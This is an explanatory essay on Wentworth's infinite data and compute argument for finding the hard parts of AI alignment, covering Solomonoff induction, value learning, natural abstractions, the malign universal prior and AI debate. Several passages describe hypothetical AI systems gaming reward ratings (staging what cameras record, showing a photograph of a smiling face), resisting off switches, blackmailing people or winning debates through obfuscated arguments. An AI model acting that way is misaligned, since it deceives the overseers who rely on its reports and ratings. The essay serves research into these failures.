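# John Wentworth's infinite data and compute argument in AI alignment

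## What the argument says and where it came from

The infinite data and compute argument is a way to work out which parts of AI alignment are hard by assuming unlimited data and computing power and considering which problems would remain. AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems do what people intend and want. Researchers in the field worry that a system can become very capable while pursuing something other than what its designers had in mind.

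John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* in August 2020 as a two-minute reference post on LessWrong, a web forum that carries a good deal of alignment research. In a later essay, *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, he calls the field "preparadigmatic", meaning that its members still disagree about which questions to ask and what they can safely ignore. The 2020 post proposes one thing they can ignore, and Wentworth meant it as a standard explanation of an already familiar kind of argument, so that he could link to it instead of repeating it.

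### The steps

The argument begins with ordinary planning. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles thinks about which roads are fastest or prettiest, but not about petrol stations, because they are everywhere. If the same person drove an electric car, they would plan mainly around charging points. Wentworth argues that the hard parts of a problem shape the solution because solving them rules out most of the planner's options, and the easy parts can then be fitted to what remains. His later post *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* explains why the hard parts should come first. A traveller who has $1,000 and will spend $800 of it on flights gains nothing by choosing hotels before looking at flights, because the hotel plan will have to be redone.

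In AI alignment, data and compute are Wentworth's equivalent of the petrol stations. Supplies of data and compute are growing quickly, so he treats them as plentiful and considers any problem easy if more of them would solve it. The hard subproblems are those that would remain unsolved no matter how much of either a designer had.

With unlimited data and compute, prediction also becomes easy, because researchers basically know how to get the best possible forecasts from a dataset. One way is to use a low-level physics model, a simulation of the world's particles or molecules with no built-in concepts such as "tree", and apply Bayes' rule, which shifts belief towards the versions of the simulation that best match the observations. A more general way is to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor described below. Any problem that better prediction would solve is therefore easy under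 the same assumption.

The result is a test in which we assume that the world-modelling part of an AI system forecasts as well as anything could, and ask what would still go wrong. Wentworth does not expect anyone to build a system this way, but he expects the failures that remain under such a generous assumption to be the hard ones.

He also offers support from data science practice. Once data scientists have reduced a problem to predicting some dataset, they can try algorithms until one works. The hard part is turning what the client wants into a prediction problem and collecting the right data, since clients rarely arrive with the necessary data and a problem that needs only predictive power. Wentworth compares prediction to a standard interface that gives access to software libraries, theory and specialists. The difficulty is in translating a real objective into that interface while still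 consistently getting what one wanted. He gives no figures for this observation, but it doesn't depend on infinite data or compute, so a reader who distrusts idealised predictors can still accept it.

### What perfect prediction would look like

Ray Solomonoff worked out his method of induction in the 1960s. The data is a string of bits, and the hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer could run. Each program gets a positive starting weight that depends only on its length, and shorter programs get more. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for every bit. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million.

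The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that would produce it. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, write this as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

where the sum leaves out programs that merely add superfluous bits to the end of a shorter one. To forecast the next bit, the predictor divides: the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Programs whose output contradicts the data drop out of the sum, and the survivors vote according to their weights. Suppose the data so far is a hundred 1s in a row. A fair coin would produce that string with a probability of about 10^(−30), whereas a program that prints 1s forever is very short. The predictor will be close to certain that another 1 is coming.

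How good are the forecasts? Let μ be the true source of the bits, which may itself be partly random. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the predictor gives to the next bit and the probability that μ gives to it, and square that difference. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these squared errors, over an endless sequence, is at most

K(μ) × (ln 2)/2

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. That figure covers the whole future, however long the sequence runs. Giving a probability of one half to something certain costs 0.25, so 347 pays for fewer than 1,400 errors of that size, ever. Spread over a million predictions, it leaves a typical error of less than two percentage points.

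The theorem's guarantee applies only if the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. The predictor itself is uncomputable. Adding up the weights requires knowing what every program will eventually output, and no general procedure can determine even whether an arbitrary program will halt. A computer with unlimited time could approach M(x) from below, but there would be no way to determine how close it had come. This is why Wentworth refers to approximations to Solomonoff induction, and why "infinite compute" is, strictly speaking, slightly less than the ideal requires.

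The constant also depends on the choice of universal computer. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, points out that building useful concepts into the machine beforehand can shorten the description of the source and so reduce the error. He also considers a predictor that is trained on algebra questions and then suddenly asked about linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description, so K rises and the theorem allows for new mistakes. None of this weakens the argument much if data is unlimited, because any finite total of errors becomes negligible over a long enough sequence, but it would matter a great deal with a fixed dataset.

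The theorem gives accurate forecasts of the next bit. It doesn't show which of the forecast futures people would welcome, or how to find the part of a program that predicts well that corresponds to anything people care about (the problem of pointing to values).

### Why removing a constraint is informative

Two days after publishing the post, Wentworth told a reader, John Maxwell, in a reply that the strategy behind it was problem relaxation. Relaxing a problem means removing one of its constraints, solving what is left, and using that solution as a guide to the original problem.

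Let R be the set of designs that solve some alignment problem with realistic data and hardware, and let U be the set of designs that solve it when both are unlimited. A design that works within the limits still works without them, since nobody has to use the extra resources, so every member of R is also a member of U. If U is empty, then R must be empty too. But R may be empty even if U is not, because every design in U might need a computer that nobody can build.

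It follows that the relaxed problem can never be harder than the original, and Wentworth treats any appearance to the contrary as a sign that someone has made a mistake. The same logic does not prove that a given problem is hard, because researchers who fail to find a member of U have not shown that U is empty. They may have lacked the right idea. Wentworth allows for this by calling a problem that nobody knows how to solve, even with infinite data and compute, a good *candidate* for a hard one.

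The relation between R and U implies that a problem unlimited resources can't solve is also impossible with real ones, but not that a problem they can solve is easy in practice. The second claim rests entirely on the premise that data and compute are becoming cheap, and even cheap data and compute are far from infinite. Chess, for example, could be solved by exhaustive search with unlimited compute, but it remains unsolved.

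### From chess to alignment

Claude Shannon described a complete method for playing chess perfectly in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The player lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every line of play ends. Every line must end because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The player then marks each ending as a win, a loss or a draw, and works backwards to the present position.

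Shannon then explained why no machine would ever carry this out. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120 lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10^106. He therefore proposed a program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula. The formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with adjustments for factors such as mobility and weak pawns. This practical program kept the ideal program's branching search but replaced the exact result with an estimate.

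Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, built a method on this example. His essay *Unbounded analysis* is part of what he and others wrote between about 2015 and 2017 for Arbital, a would-be successor to Wikipedia. An "unbounded solution", in his terms, is a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Shannon described one for chess in 1950, but it took another 47 years and several new insights before IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

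Yudkowsky compares Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who in 1836 wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess dictates the next. He had noticed the branching that makes chess difficult but had no idea that a machine could search through the branches, so more gears would not have helped him. Yudkowsky concludes that a person who cannot state a program that solves a problem even in principle is confused about what work the problem requires. The "methodology of unbounded analysis" is to separate out pieces of the alignment problem and look for unbounded solutions to them.

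The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has chosen research problems in much the same way. In *MIRI's Approach*, the institute asks what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Its example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program. A brute-force predictor could forecast its own sensor readings extremely well, but its hypotheses are opaque programs in which nothing is labeled "carbon atom". This relaxation is more drastic than Wentworth's because it simplifies the goal as well as removing the limits on computing.

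In the top-rated comment under Wentworth's post, the researcher Abram Demski named Yudkowsky's essay as the standard reference for the idea and added that the essay was not yet available on LessWrong. The forum's team has since imported it along with the rest of Arbital's public content, as they announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

Another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, had turned the idea into general advice a few months before Wentworth wrote. Turner's *Problem relaxation as a tactic* quotes Yudkowsky's passage on chess and describes a case from Turner's work. In 2018 he was trying to define "impact" so that an AI system could avoid having too much of it. Each definition he tried failed. A system penalized for every side effect will try to stop people from breaking their own vases, while one penalized only for effects that are its own fault has a reason to blackmail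 people into breaking vases for it.

So Turner began assuming constraints away. Assuming infinite computing power did not help, and neither did assuming a perfect model of the world. When he assumed he had a complete mathematical statement of human preferences, the answer looked almost trivial: a harmful impact is a drop in how well those preferences can be satisfied from now on. Nobody has such a statement, so he dropped that assumption and instead penalised changes in the system's ability to achieve any of a range of goals. He called the result Attainable Utility Preservation, and by his own account it still has loopholes.

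Turner tells the story to recommend relaxing problems in general, but the order of events bears on Wentworth's argument. Turner first assumed unlimited compute and predictive power, and was as stuck as before. He began to make progress when he assumed a specification of what humans want. This is one anecdote, and Turner admits to tidying it up, but it is what Wentworth's test would lead one to expect.

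Donald Hobson, also commenting on the 2020 post, gave a different reason for assuming infinite compute. In his view, the assumption is mainly useful for learning which parts of a problem can be solved without waiting for the rest, rather than which parts are hard. Good finite algorithms tend towards some tidy behaviour in the limit, so an algorithm that needs infinite resources is a sensible starting point for finding finite approximations. Such an algorithm is also usually easier to find. For example, brute-force search is simpler than backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network during training.

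Shannon's paper fits Hobson's description better than Wentworth's. The ideal chess program was valuable because it worked in theory and because engineers could then spend decades reducing it to something computers could run. Wentworth wants to list the problems for which nobody can write even an ideal program. The two purposes are compatible, but they set different standards. An infinite algorithm that leads to no usable approximation fails by Hobson's standard, while for Wentworth its existence is enough to take a problem off the list of hard ones.

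## How to apply the test, with human values as the example

Wentworth puts the test in a single question, which leaves several choices to whoever uses it. Written out in order, the steps are:

1. State the goal.
2. Replace the part of the system that models the world with an ideal predictor.
3. Name exactly which data are unlimited.
4. Ask what still fails.
5. Look for any other ideal design that avoids the failure.
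6. Restore realistic limits on data and compute, and see what changes.

The 2020 post covers steps 2 and 4. Step 5 comes from Wentworth's reply to John Maxwell, who had suggested that some failures might be quirks of one idealised algorithm. Wentworth agreed and said his post probably hadn't stressed the point enough. A problem is easy if designers can solve it just by leaving out Solomonoff induction.

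The remaining steps spell out what Wentworth does in other essays. Naming the data matters because "unlimited data" could mean camera footage, the position of every molecule, or correct answers to every question about what people want. Assuming access to those answers means assuming that most of the alignment problem is already solved.

Restoring the limits partly tests the idealisation. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says he studies ideal agents because he expects real ones to approach them, but that a mismatch with real agents is a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. His example is financial markets. Some well-known theorems imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system of trades, the system must maximise a single measure of value. Wentworth found that even ideal markets don't do this, because the trades they will accept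 depend on how wealth has moved between the traders. He blamed a hidden assumption in the theorems.

### What is scarce when information is free

In this example, the goal is an AI system that learns what people value and acts on it. Wentworth had already worked through much of this case in *Alignment as Translation* (2020), where he imagines the price of compute and information falling to zero. Software would then have an accurate model of the world down to the molecules and could run any query on it. The unlimited data consist of observations of the physical world and don't include a list of what people want.

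Wentworth argues that a way to tell the software what to do remains scarce. The model could predict the vibrations in the air when somebody says "cat" and every cell of a cat, but nothing in it would connect the two. Concepts such as "cat" would only get in the way of a predictor that can track the parts individually. But people describe what they want with such concepts, so someone or something has to translate.

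Wentworth goes through the ways this might happen, comparing each to translating from English into Korean. Programmers now translate by hand, and even a "high-level" programming language such as Python has no built-in representation of an oak tree. Better tools would help as a dictionary helps a translator. But to compile the dictionary, someone would have to define "tree" in terms of low-level observations, and anyone who could do that would probably have easier options than writing a new programming language.

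Another approach is to reward the system for good translations, like paying Korean speakers when they happen to produce the right Korean sentence. The person paying then needs a way to check the sentence. Wentworth allows that clever tricks might help, such as having a second group translate the Korean back into English and rewarding both groups if the result matches the original. But he had seen no compelling evidence that specifying rewards was easier than specifying the goal directly.

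Teaching by example looks more natural. The teacher points to a tree and says "tree", then to a car and says "car". In Wentworth's version, though, the Korean speakers don't realise they are supposed to be learning a language. They received instructions in Korean, but these were a bad translation of what the teacher meant.

Wentworth describes a chicken-and-egg problem in using an AI system to do the translating. People would need to convey only one instruction themselves, something like "please learn this language", and the system could learn the rest from examples. But the system can't help convey that first instruction, because until it has understood the instruction correctly, it has no reason to treat the examples as a language lesson. Wentworth regards this as real progress, since conveying one phrase is much less work than conveying a whole language, but a mistake in that phrase would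 spoil everything after it.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in his Alignment Newsletter, liked this view of alignment but doubted that translation was the central problem. If bad translations were the main source of risk, he would work on undo buttons and off switches. He thought those solutions fail because an AI system may be optimising for something and might therefore deliberately stop people from using them.

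In an exchange under the essay, Shah argued that making AI systems act slowly and reversibly would remove perhaps 95% of the problems. People could then use that system to help design one that removes 99%, and so on. Wentworth replied that a dictionary that is 95% accurate doesn't help its owner find the mistakes. Asking for "what I should say to convey X" and asking for "what you would say to convey X" might produce nearly identical results until everything went wrong. If the data determine a quantity only to within 5%, clever processing of the same data won't reduce the error.

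Under the test's assumptions, that reply is hard to answer, because better prediction adds no information about what people want. Shah's proposal does add some, since people watch what each system does before they build the next. It works to the extent that they notice the mistakes, and Wentworth expects them to miss many of the important ones.

### Containing values and pointing to them

Eight days after the infinite data post, Wentworth published *Alignment By Default*, which applies the test to human values. He imagines a model that simulates every molecule in some group of humans. In one sense this model has learned human values, since it can predict anything their values would lead them to say or do. The model contains those values in the same way the people do.

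Accurate prediction guarantees only that the simulation contains human values somewhere. Nothing marks which part of the simulation they are, and Wentworth argues that pointing to them is the hard part. Similarly, a molecule-level model of a forest contains all the facts about trees but has no variable for "tree".

We also have to point to the right thing. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), one of a series of annual posts on Wentworth's research, gives the example of someone who has planted a tree. They want the tree to actually be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a concept in their picture of the world, and there is no general method for matching such concepts to structures outside the person's head.

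An earlier post in the series, *The Plan* (2021), summarises the whole problem in a list of unsolved questions. How could researchers calculate what a person wants, in a form that an automated optimiser can use, if they had unlimited compute and an atomically precise scan of the person's brain, body and surroundings? Wentworth thought the field didn't yet know how to frame this question, let alone answer it.

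Since the molecule-level design fails, the next step is to look for another. One candidate, from *The Plan*, is to simulate humans working on the alignment problem for a very long time. Wentworth knew of no flaw that would probably be fatal to this strategy. If the simulation is accurate, the simulated researchers should do at least as well as real ones would. With unlimited compute and a perfect model of some researchers, a designer could read their report instead of searching for human values. The designer would still have to find the researchers and their report in the model, but that seems much easier than finding human values.

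This weakens the case for calling value learning hard in the strict sense, since at least one ideal design might avoid the problem. It helps less with building a real system, because the builders have no such simulation. Most practical versions of the strategy involve training a machine learning system to imitate humans.

### What changes under realistic limits

One commenter on *Alignment as Translation* asked why an AI system would model the world at a low level instead of using concepts at many levels, as people do. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited data and compute will often use concepts at many levels. But he said this makes translation easier only if those concepts resemble human ones, and that the only reason to expect a resemblance is that the structure of the world itself favours certain concepts.

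In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that it does. Researchers had already found neural networks, trained only to predict, in which a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons responds to trees. This happens across a range of designs and datasets, so it probably isn't an accident of one network. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps all the information about an object that matters far away from it and leaves out the rest. The exact position of a molecule in a leaf makes no predictable difference to an observer across a field, because the random motion of the air between them wipes out the signal.

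He sets out the simplest example, a gas in a box, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If an observer starts with even slight uncertainty, then after a short time only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box help them predict the gas's motion. A superintelligent observer would be left with the same three quantities as a human. Only an omniscient observer, who knew the starting positions exactly and could simulate every collision, would do better.

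The test assumes a nearly omniscient predictor, which removes a pressure that would push a real system towards human-like concepts. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it has to use summaries. If the same summaries work best for both humans and networks, less translation between their concepts is needed.

That seems to make the realistic problem easier than the idealised one, which is impossible because removing limits on data and compute can't make a problem harder. The contradiction disappears because someone with unlimited compute doesn't have to use the molecule-level model. They can still train an ordinary, limited network and look inside it for a concept of human values. If that works, pointing to values was never hard in the strict sense, and the molecule-level model was a poor choice of design.

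Wentworth thought that "human" is clearly a natural abstraction, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. In a later comment, he said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed a subtlety. He was confident that the things people care *about*, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are, since cultures agree far less about values than about trees.

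Reviewers raised the same issue. One pointed out that "human values" in its ordinary sense is full of contradictions, so a system that found that concept and maximised it might produce a lot of showy virtue and little good. The values that an ideal philosopher would settle on after long reflection are a better target, but the reviewer wouldn't recognise that concept even after ten examples. A commenter on the 2025 update suggested that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind, in which case an AI system has less reason to form them. The gas example doesn't answer this objection, because energy and volume don't depend on the observer.

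### From having the concept to acting on it

Even if a network represents human values in a simple way, something must make the system act on them. The obvious method is to collect data on what people want, such as ratings of the system's behaviour, and train the system on those data. Wentworth objects that any such data are at best a proxy for values, and that a good enough learner will model the proxy.

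Wentworth saw one way this might still turn out well. Suppose the ratings are so noisy that they are consistent with what people really want. A network that already has a simple representation of values could then score well by using it, and might never learn to model the rating process, even though doing so would score better. This requires a "window" in which the data are good enough for the network to pick out values but too poor for it to learn how the ratings were made. He warned that the window may not exist.

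He put the chance of this training step working at 10 to 20%, given a simple representation of values. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such a representation gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He guessed maybe half that in the long term, since the first aligned system would also have to align its successors.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* repeats Wentworth's rough 10% estimate for alignment by default. He expects the part about natural abstractions to basically work, but not the part about rewarding networks and fixing problems as they appear. The 2025 update gives no odds. The "better than a 50/50 chance" in *The Plan* refers to his own research programme succeeding in time, not to alignment by default. Wentworth had been aiming straight for human values, but by *The Plan − 2022 Update* he thought that researchers should find out which of several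 targets an AI system can naturally represent. Another candidate is corrigibility, which roughly means a willingness to accept correction.

Wentworth explained his pessimism about training in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue with Eli Tyre. Tyre asked whether a trillion labelled examples of happy situations would give an AI system a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth thought the system would acquire the concept even without labels, just by learning to predict, but he treated whether its planning would aim at that concept as a separate question. Wherever happiness and high ratings differ during training, the system gets more reward by pursuing the ratings, so he expected it to end up aiming at the rating process.

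An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that what people want differs from what gets rated highly in 2% of cases, and that the labels follow the ratings, except that 10% of them are flipped at random. An ideal Bayesian learner starts out favouring the intended goal by 1,000 to 1, as it would under Solomonoff's weighting if that goal took ten fewer bits to describe.

In 98% of cases the two goals predict the same label, so the label is no evidence either way. In the other 2%, the label matches the proxy nine times out of ten. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of the proxy by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each mismatch divides them by 9. The average evidence for the proxy per label is therefore

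0.02 × (0.9 − 0.1) × ln 9 ≈ 0.035 nats

where a nat is the amount of evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Odds of 1,000 to 1 amount to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so they are typically gone after about 200 labels. Only about four of those labels concern cases where the two goals differ. After 1,000 labels, the odds typically stand at nearly two trillion to one for the proxy. More data of the same kind make the result worse.

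We can use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of Wentworth's window. Suppose the learner also considers an unrelated goal that disagrees with what people want in half of all cases, and the learner's initial odds favor that goal over the intended one by a million to one. The intended goal catches up after about 16 labels, so the window in this example runs from about 16 labels to about 200.

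Noisier labels make the window open and close later, but they don't make it proportionally wider. If 40% of the labels are flipped instead of 10%, it opens at about 355 labels and closes at about 4,300. Bad data would therefore delay the deadline for stopping training, but somebody would still have to stop at the right moment without being able to know when the window was open. Better ratings help more. If the two goals differ in only 0.02% of cases, the window still opens at about 16 labels but stays open until about 20,000. With unlimited labels, it eventually closes unless the two goals never differ.

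Tyre wondered why a small difference should matter, and Wentworth answered that it wouldn't if it were small everywhere. If the ratings are never off by more than ε, the highest-rated option can be worse than the best one by at most 2ε, because its rating may be up to ε too high and the best option's rating up to ε too low. The danger comes from ratings that are nearly right in most situations and wildly wrong in a few, because a powerful planner looking for high ratings will seek out those few. If the raters judge the world from a handful of snapshots, for example, the planner could arrange whatever the cameras record and do as it likes with everything else.

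Tyre also wondered whether a system might learn simple aversions, such as one to hurting people, long before it could model the rating process in any detail, and keep some of them through the rest of training. The calculation above can't settle this, because an ideal Bayesian learner ends up with the same odds whatever order the labels arrive in.

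## Where the test gives wrong or empty answers

The order of the training data may affect a real network but doesn't affect the ideal learner, so the test can miss problems and safeguards that depend on how training proceeds. It can also make a problem look hard when the difficulty comes from the idealised algorithm.

### When the ideal predictor causes the trouble

The best-known case is the malign universal prior. The universal prior is the set of starting weights Solomonoff induction gives to programs. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of those programs would contain scheming agents who could sway the forecasts. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

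Suppose the predictor has to forecast what a particular person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the typing. The second may be shorter, because the early universe could be simpler to describe than a person, and Solomonoff's weights ignore how long a program runs. A third, more roundabout program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If that universe has very simple laws, this program might be the shortest of all.

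The inhabitants of a simulated universe may have goals of their own. They could work out that their universe is simple enough to influence somebody's predictions, produce accurate forecasts for a long time, and then alter a forecast when an important decision depends on it. Xu argues that this treachery doesn't make the program longer than one that just predicts well, because it comes from the simulated beings' plans and nobody has to write it into the program.

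Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough to specify such a universe, using Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. The ordinary program also needs bits to specify where in our universe to find the sensor. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that the simulators can specify much of this information with few bits because they only care about influencing decision makers. With weights of 2^(−ℓ), a program that is 30 bits shorter gets about a billion times as much weight.

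However, the inhabitants would have trouble finding out how anyone reads their universe. In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence would reduce. Christiano replied that very few ways of reading a universe happen to pick out an ordinary camera either, and that the inhabitants could deliberately cover many ways of reading at once.

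Wyeth used to reject the argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign. He now thinks Solomonoff induction is somewhat vulnerable because it doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts. But for another universe to influence its predictions, that universe would need simple laws and intelligent life that evolves fairly early, strongly wants to influence other universes and has a great deal of computing power. He guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

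### Allowed, not required

John Maxwell suggested that some failures might be quirks of one idealised algorithm, with the malign prior in mind as an example. Wentworth replied that designers may use Solomonoff induction but don't have to.

Researchers disagree about whether leaving out Solomonoff induction would help. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, argued that the danger applies to any powerful enough system that prefers simple explanations and frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Such a system might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and try to please the simulators. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi also argues that the danger does not depend on Solomonoff induction.

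In his review of Xu's essay, Wentworth relied on the theorem that limits the predictor's total error. Programs that keep making bad forecasts lose their weight, so enough data should remove their influence in any computable world. The theorem no longer applies when the forecasts affect the world, because the world then depends on an uncomputable predictor and is no longer computable. He expected the malign prior to stop being a problem once researchers understood how to build predictors that are part of the world they predict.

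Christiano replied that a harmful program could stay accurate except on important decisions where nobody would ever learn the right answer. Even where people do learn it, the theorem doesn't rule out a single disastrous forecast, because a completely wrong forecast adds only 1 to the total squared error, and the limit in the earlier example was 347. But Christiano agreed that the malign prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. Nobody has shown that every good design would have this problem, so the test gives only a weak reason to count it among the hard subproblems.

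### Giving a fixed design more power

Relaxing a problem cannot make it harder, because designers can ignore the extra resources. But a particular design that works with a realistic amount of compute may fail when it uses unlimited compute.

Maxwell's comment also pointed to Scott Garrabrant's concept of robustness to scale, which covers this case. A design that is robust to scaling up doesn't depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant suggests imagining that the system actually maximises whatever it is optimising for. Suppose its designers restrict it so that the easiest way to earn reward has a side effect they like. A more capable version may get around the restrictions, and the side effect will then disappear.

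A design can also fail because a system is too weak, and the infinite data and compute argument cannot reveal this because it assumes perfect predictions. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts accordingly. If it relies on a chain of 200 predicted people, with each prediction 99% reliable and any mistake spoiling the result, the chain works only about 13% of the time. Garrabrant doesn't expect designs to keep working at every lower level of ability, but wants them to fail gracefully.

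The test can also hide differences between the parts of a system. If one part proposes plans and another looks for flaws, a stronger proposer may learn to exploit the checker's blind spots. The test can miss this problem because it assumes unlimited resources for both parts, which removes the imbalance. Garrabrant accepts that people may build systems that aren't robust in all these ways, but thinks they should at least know when they do.

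### Failures that exist only under limits

AI debate shows how the test can make a problem look too easy. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

The judge needs to check only one step of the argument. If every claim rests on two smaller ones, the debaters can move in each round to the one they disagree about, and after 20 rounds they have narrowed about a million steps to one. Irving and his colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Polynomial" means that the amount grows no faster than some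 fixed power of the size of the question.) Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems such a judge could solve alone.

The test misses a problem with debate that researchers call obfuscated arguments. Real debaters may not be able to play perfectly. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but if they challenge a step at random, they will almost certainly choose a sound one and lose. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, since a correct one might look the same. The test misses this because it assumes unlimited compute, which would let the honest debater find the wrong step.

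Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say where the flaw is. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

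Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win against a dishonest estimator by breaking the question into solvable subproblems in a *stable* way, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer much. They also prove that an honest estimator using about as much computation as a dishonest prover wins on average, even if the subproblems are obfuscated.

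The 1,000-step argument isn't stable. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance, but at 99.99% per step it has a 90% chance. An estimator with limited ability may be unable to tell the two cases apart, so the protocol is designed to reject arguments of this kind, including correct ones. An honest prover must then find a stable argument for the same conclusion, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

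According to *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on safety methods that improve with more compute, Irving has suggested using theory to establish how a method behaves with enough resources, and experiments to check whether its conditions hold in practice, for example whether learning has converged. Someone who uses only the infinite data and compute argument skips those checks.

### Problems that come from training

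Neural networks learn by local search, a series of small changes that each improve the score. Training can therefore get stuck at a solution that no small change would improve, even if a much better one exists. A designer with unlimited compute could try every possible network instead. This is why considering the ideal learner couldn't answer Eli Tyre's question about aversions learned early in training. Local search might preserve them or get stuck with something harmful.

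A few weeks after Wentworth's post, Adam Shimi published a reference post in the same spirit, *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (2020). The technique, which Shimi learned from the researcher Evan Hubinger, is to start from a suspected problem and work backwards to find how ordinary training could produce it.

Shimi imagines a system that uses a camera to judge how often his friend Tom smiles, and is trained to maximise that. It could put a photograph of a smiling Tom in front of the camera. Making a real person smile all the time requires complicated actions, while the photograph gets a perfect score, and small departures from it would probably score much worse. Shimi argues that local search could therefore easily find the trick and stay with it. He concludes that this sort of cheating should be common, which matches the many examples that researchers have collected.

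The photograph problem also remains with infinite data and compute, because a better predictor would still get a perfect score by using the photograph. Obfuscated arguments would not be a problem in that setting, but they can cause trouble for the limited debaters that real training produces. Using both checks would catch both problems.

Failing to find a route through local search is harder to interpret. A route may exist that nobody has thought of, or the problem may require a completely different kind of learning algorithm. Shimi also warns that the technique suits only specific behaviours of trained systems. It is little help with general theoretical problems, such as that no set of hypotheses a real system uses will contain the exact truth about the world.

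### Assuming away the confusing part

Sometimes the test gives an empty answer because the idealisation removes the confusing part of the problem. Yudkowsky's essay on unbounded analysis describes an AI system designing a successor with the same goals. With unlimited compute, the system could simulate the successor exactly and see everything it would do before deciding whether to build it. But the system would have to be larger than any successor it simulated this way, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. The solution therefore doesn't help explain how a system could safely improve itself.

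Yudkowsky's remedy is to state exactly what the idealisation removed and make it a new requirement. Here, the system must be able to approve a successor without predicting its every action. Researchers can then try another idealisation, such as letting the system search every possible proof about its successor. Yudkowsky reports that nobody knows how to build the system even with this unlimited search, so the difficulty remains. He admits that part of it may come from using strict logic, in which case somebody should be able to show how reasoning with probabilities avoids that part.

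Theorists can also hide a difficulty inside a formula. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, combines Solomonoff induction with planning for reward. It is fully specified as long as a perfect barrier separates it from its environment and lets only observations and actions through. Without the barrier, the agent might drop an anvil on its own head, and nobody has an ideal design that handles this case. A theorist could add a "residual term" to the formula to represent the value of everything the agent's actions do to its own hardware. But unless the theorist can say how to calculate that term, there is no program to run, even on an infinite computer. Yudkowsky says one warning sign of a hidden difficulty is that the paper was too easy to write.

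Wentworth's test carries the same risk, because a predictor that simulates every particle in the world can't be part of that world. Taking the assumption of infinite data and compute literally therefore leaves out the problems of an agent that must reason about itself. If those problems matter for the goal, Yudkowsky's remedy would be to require that the system fit inside the world it models.

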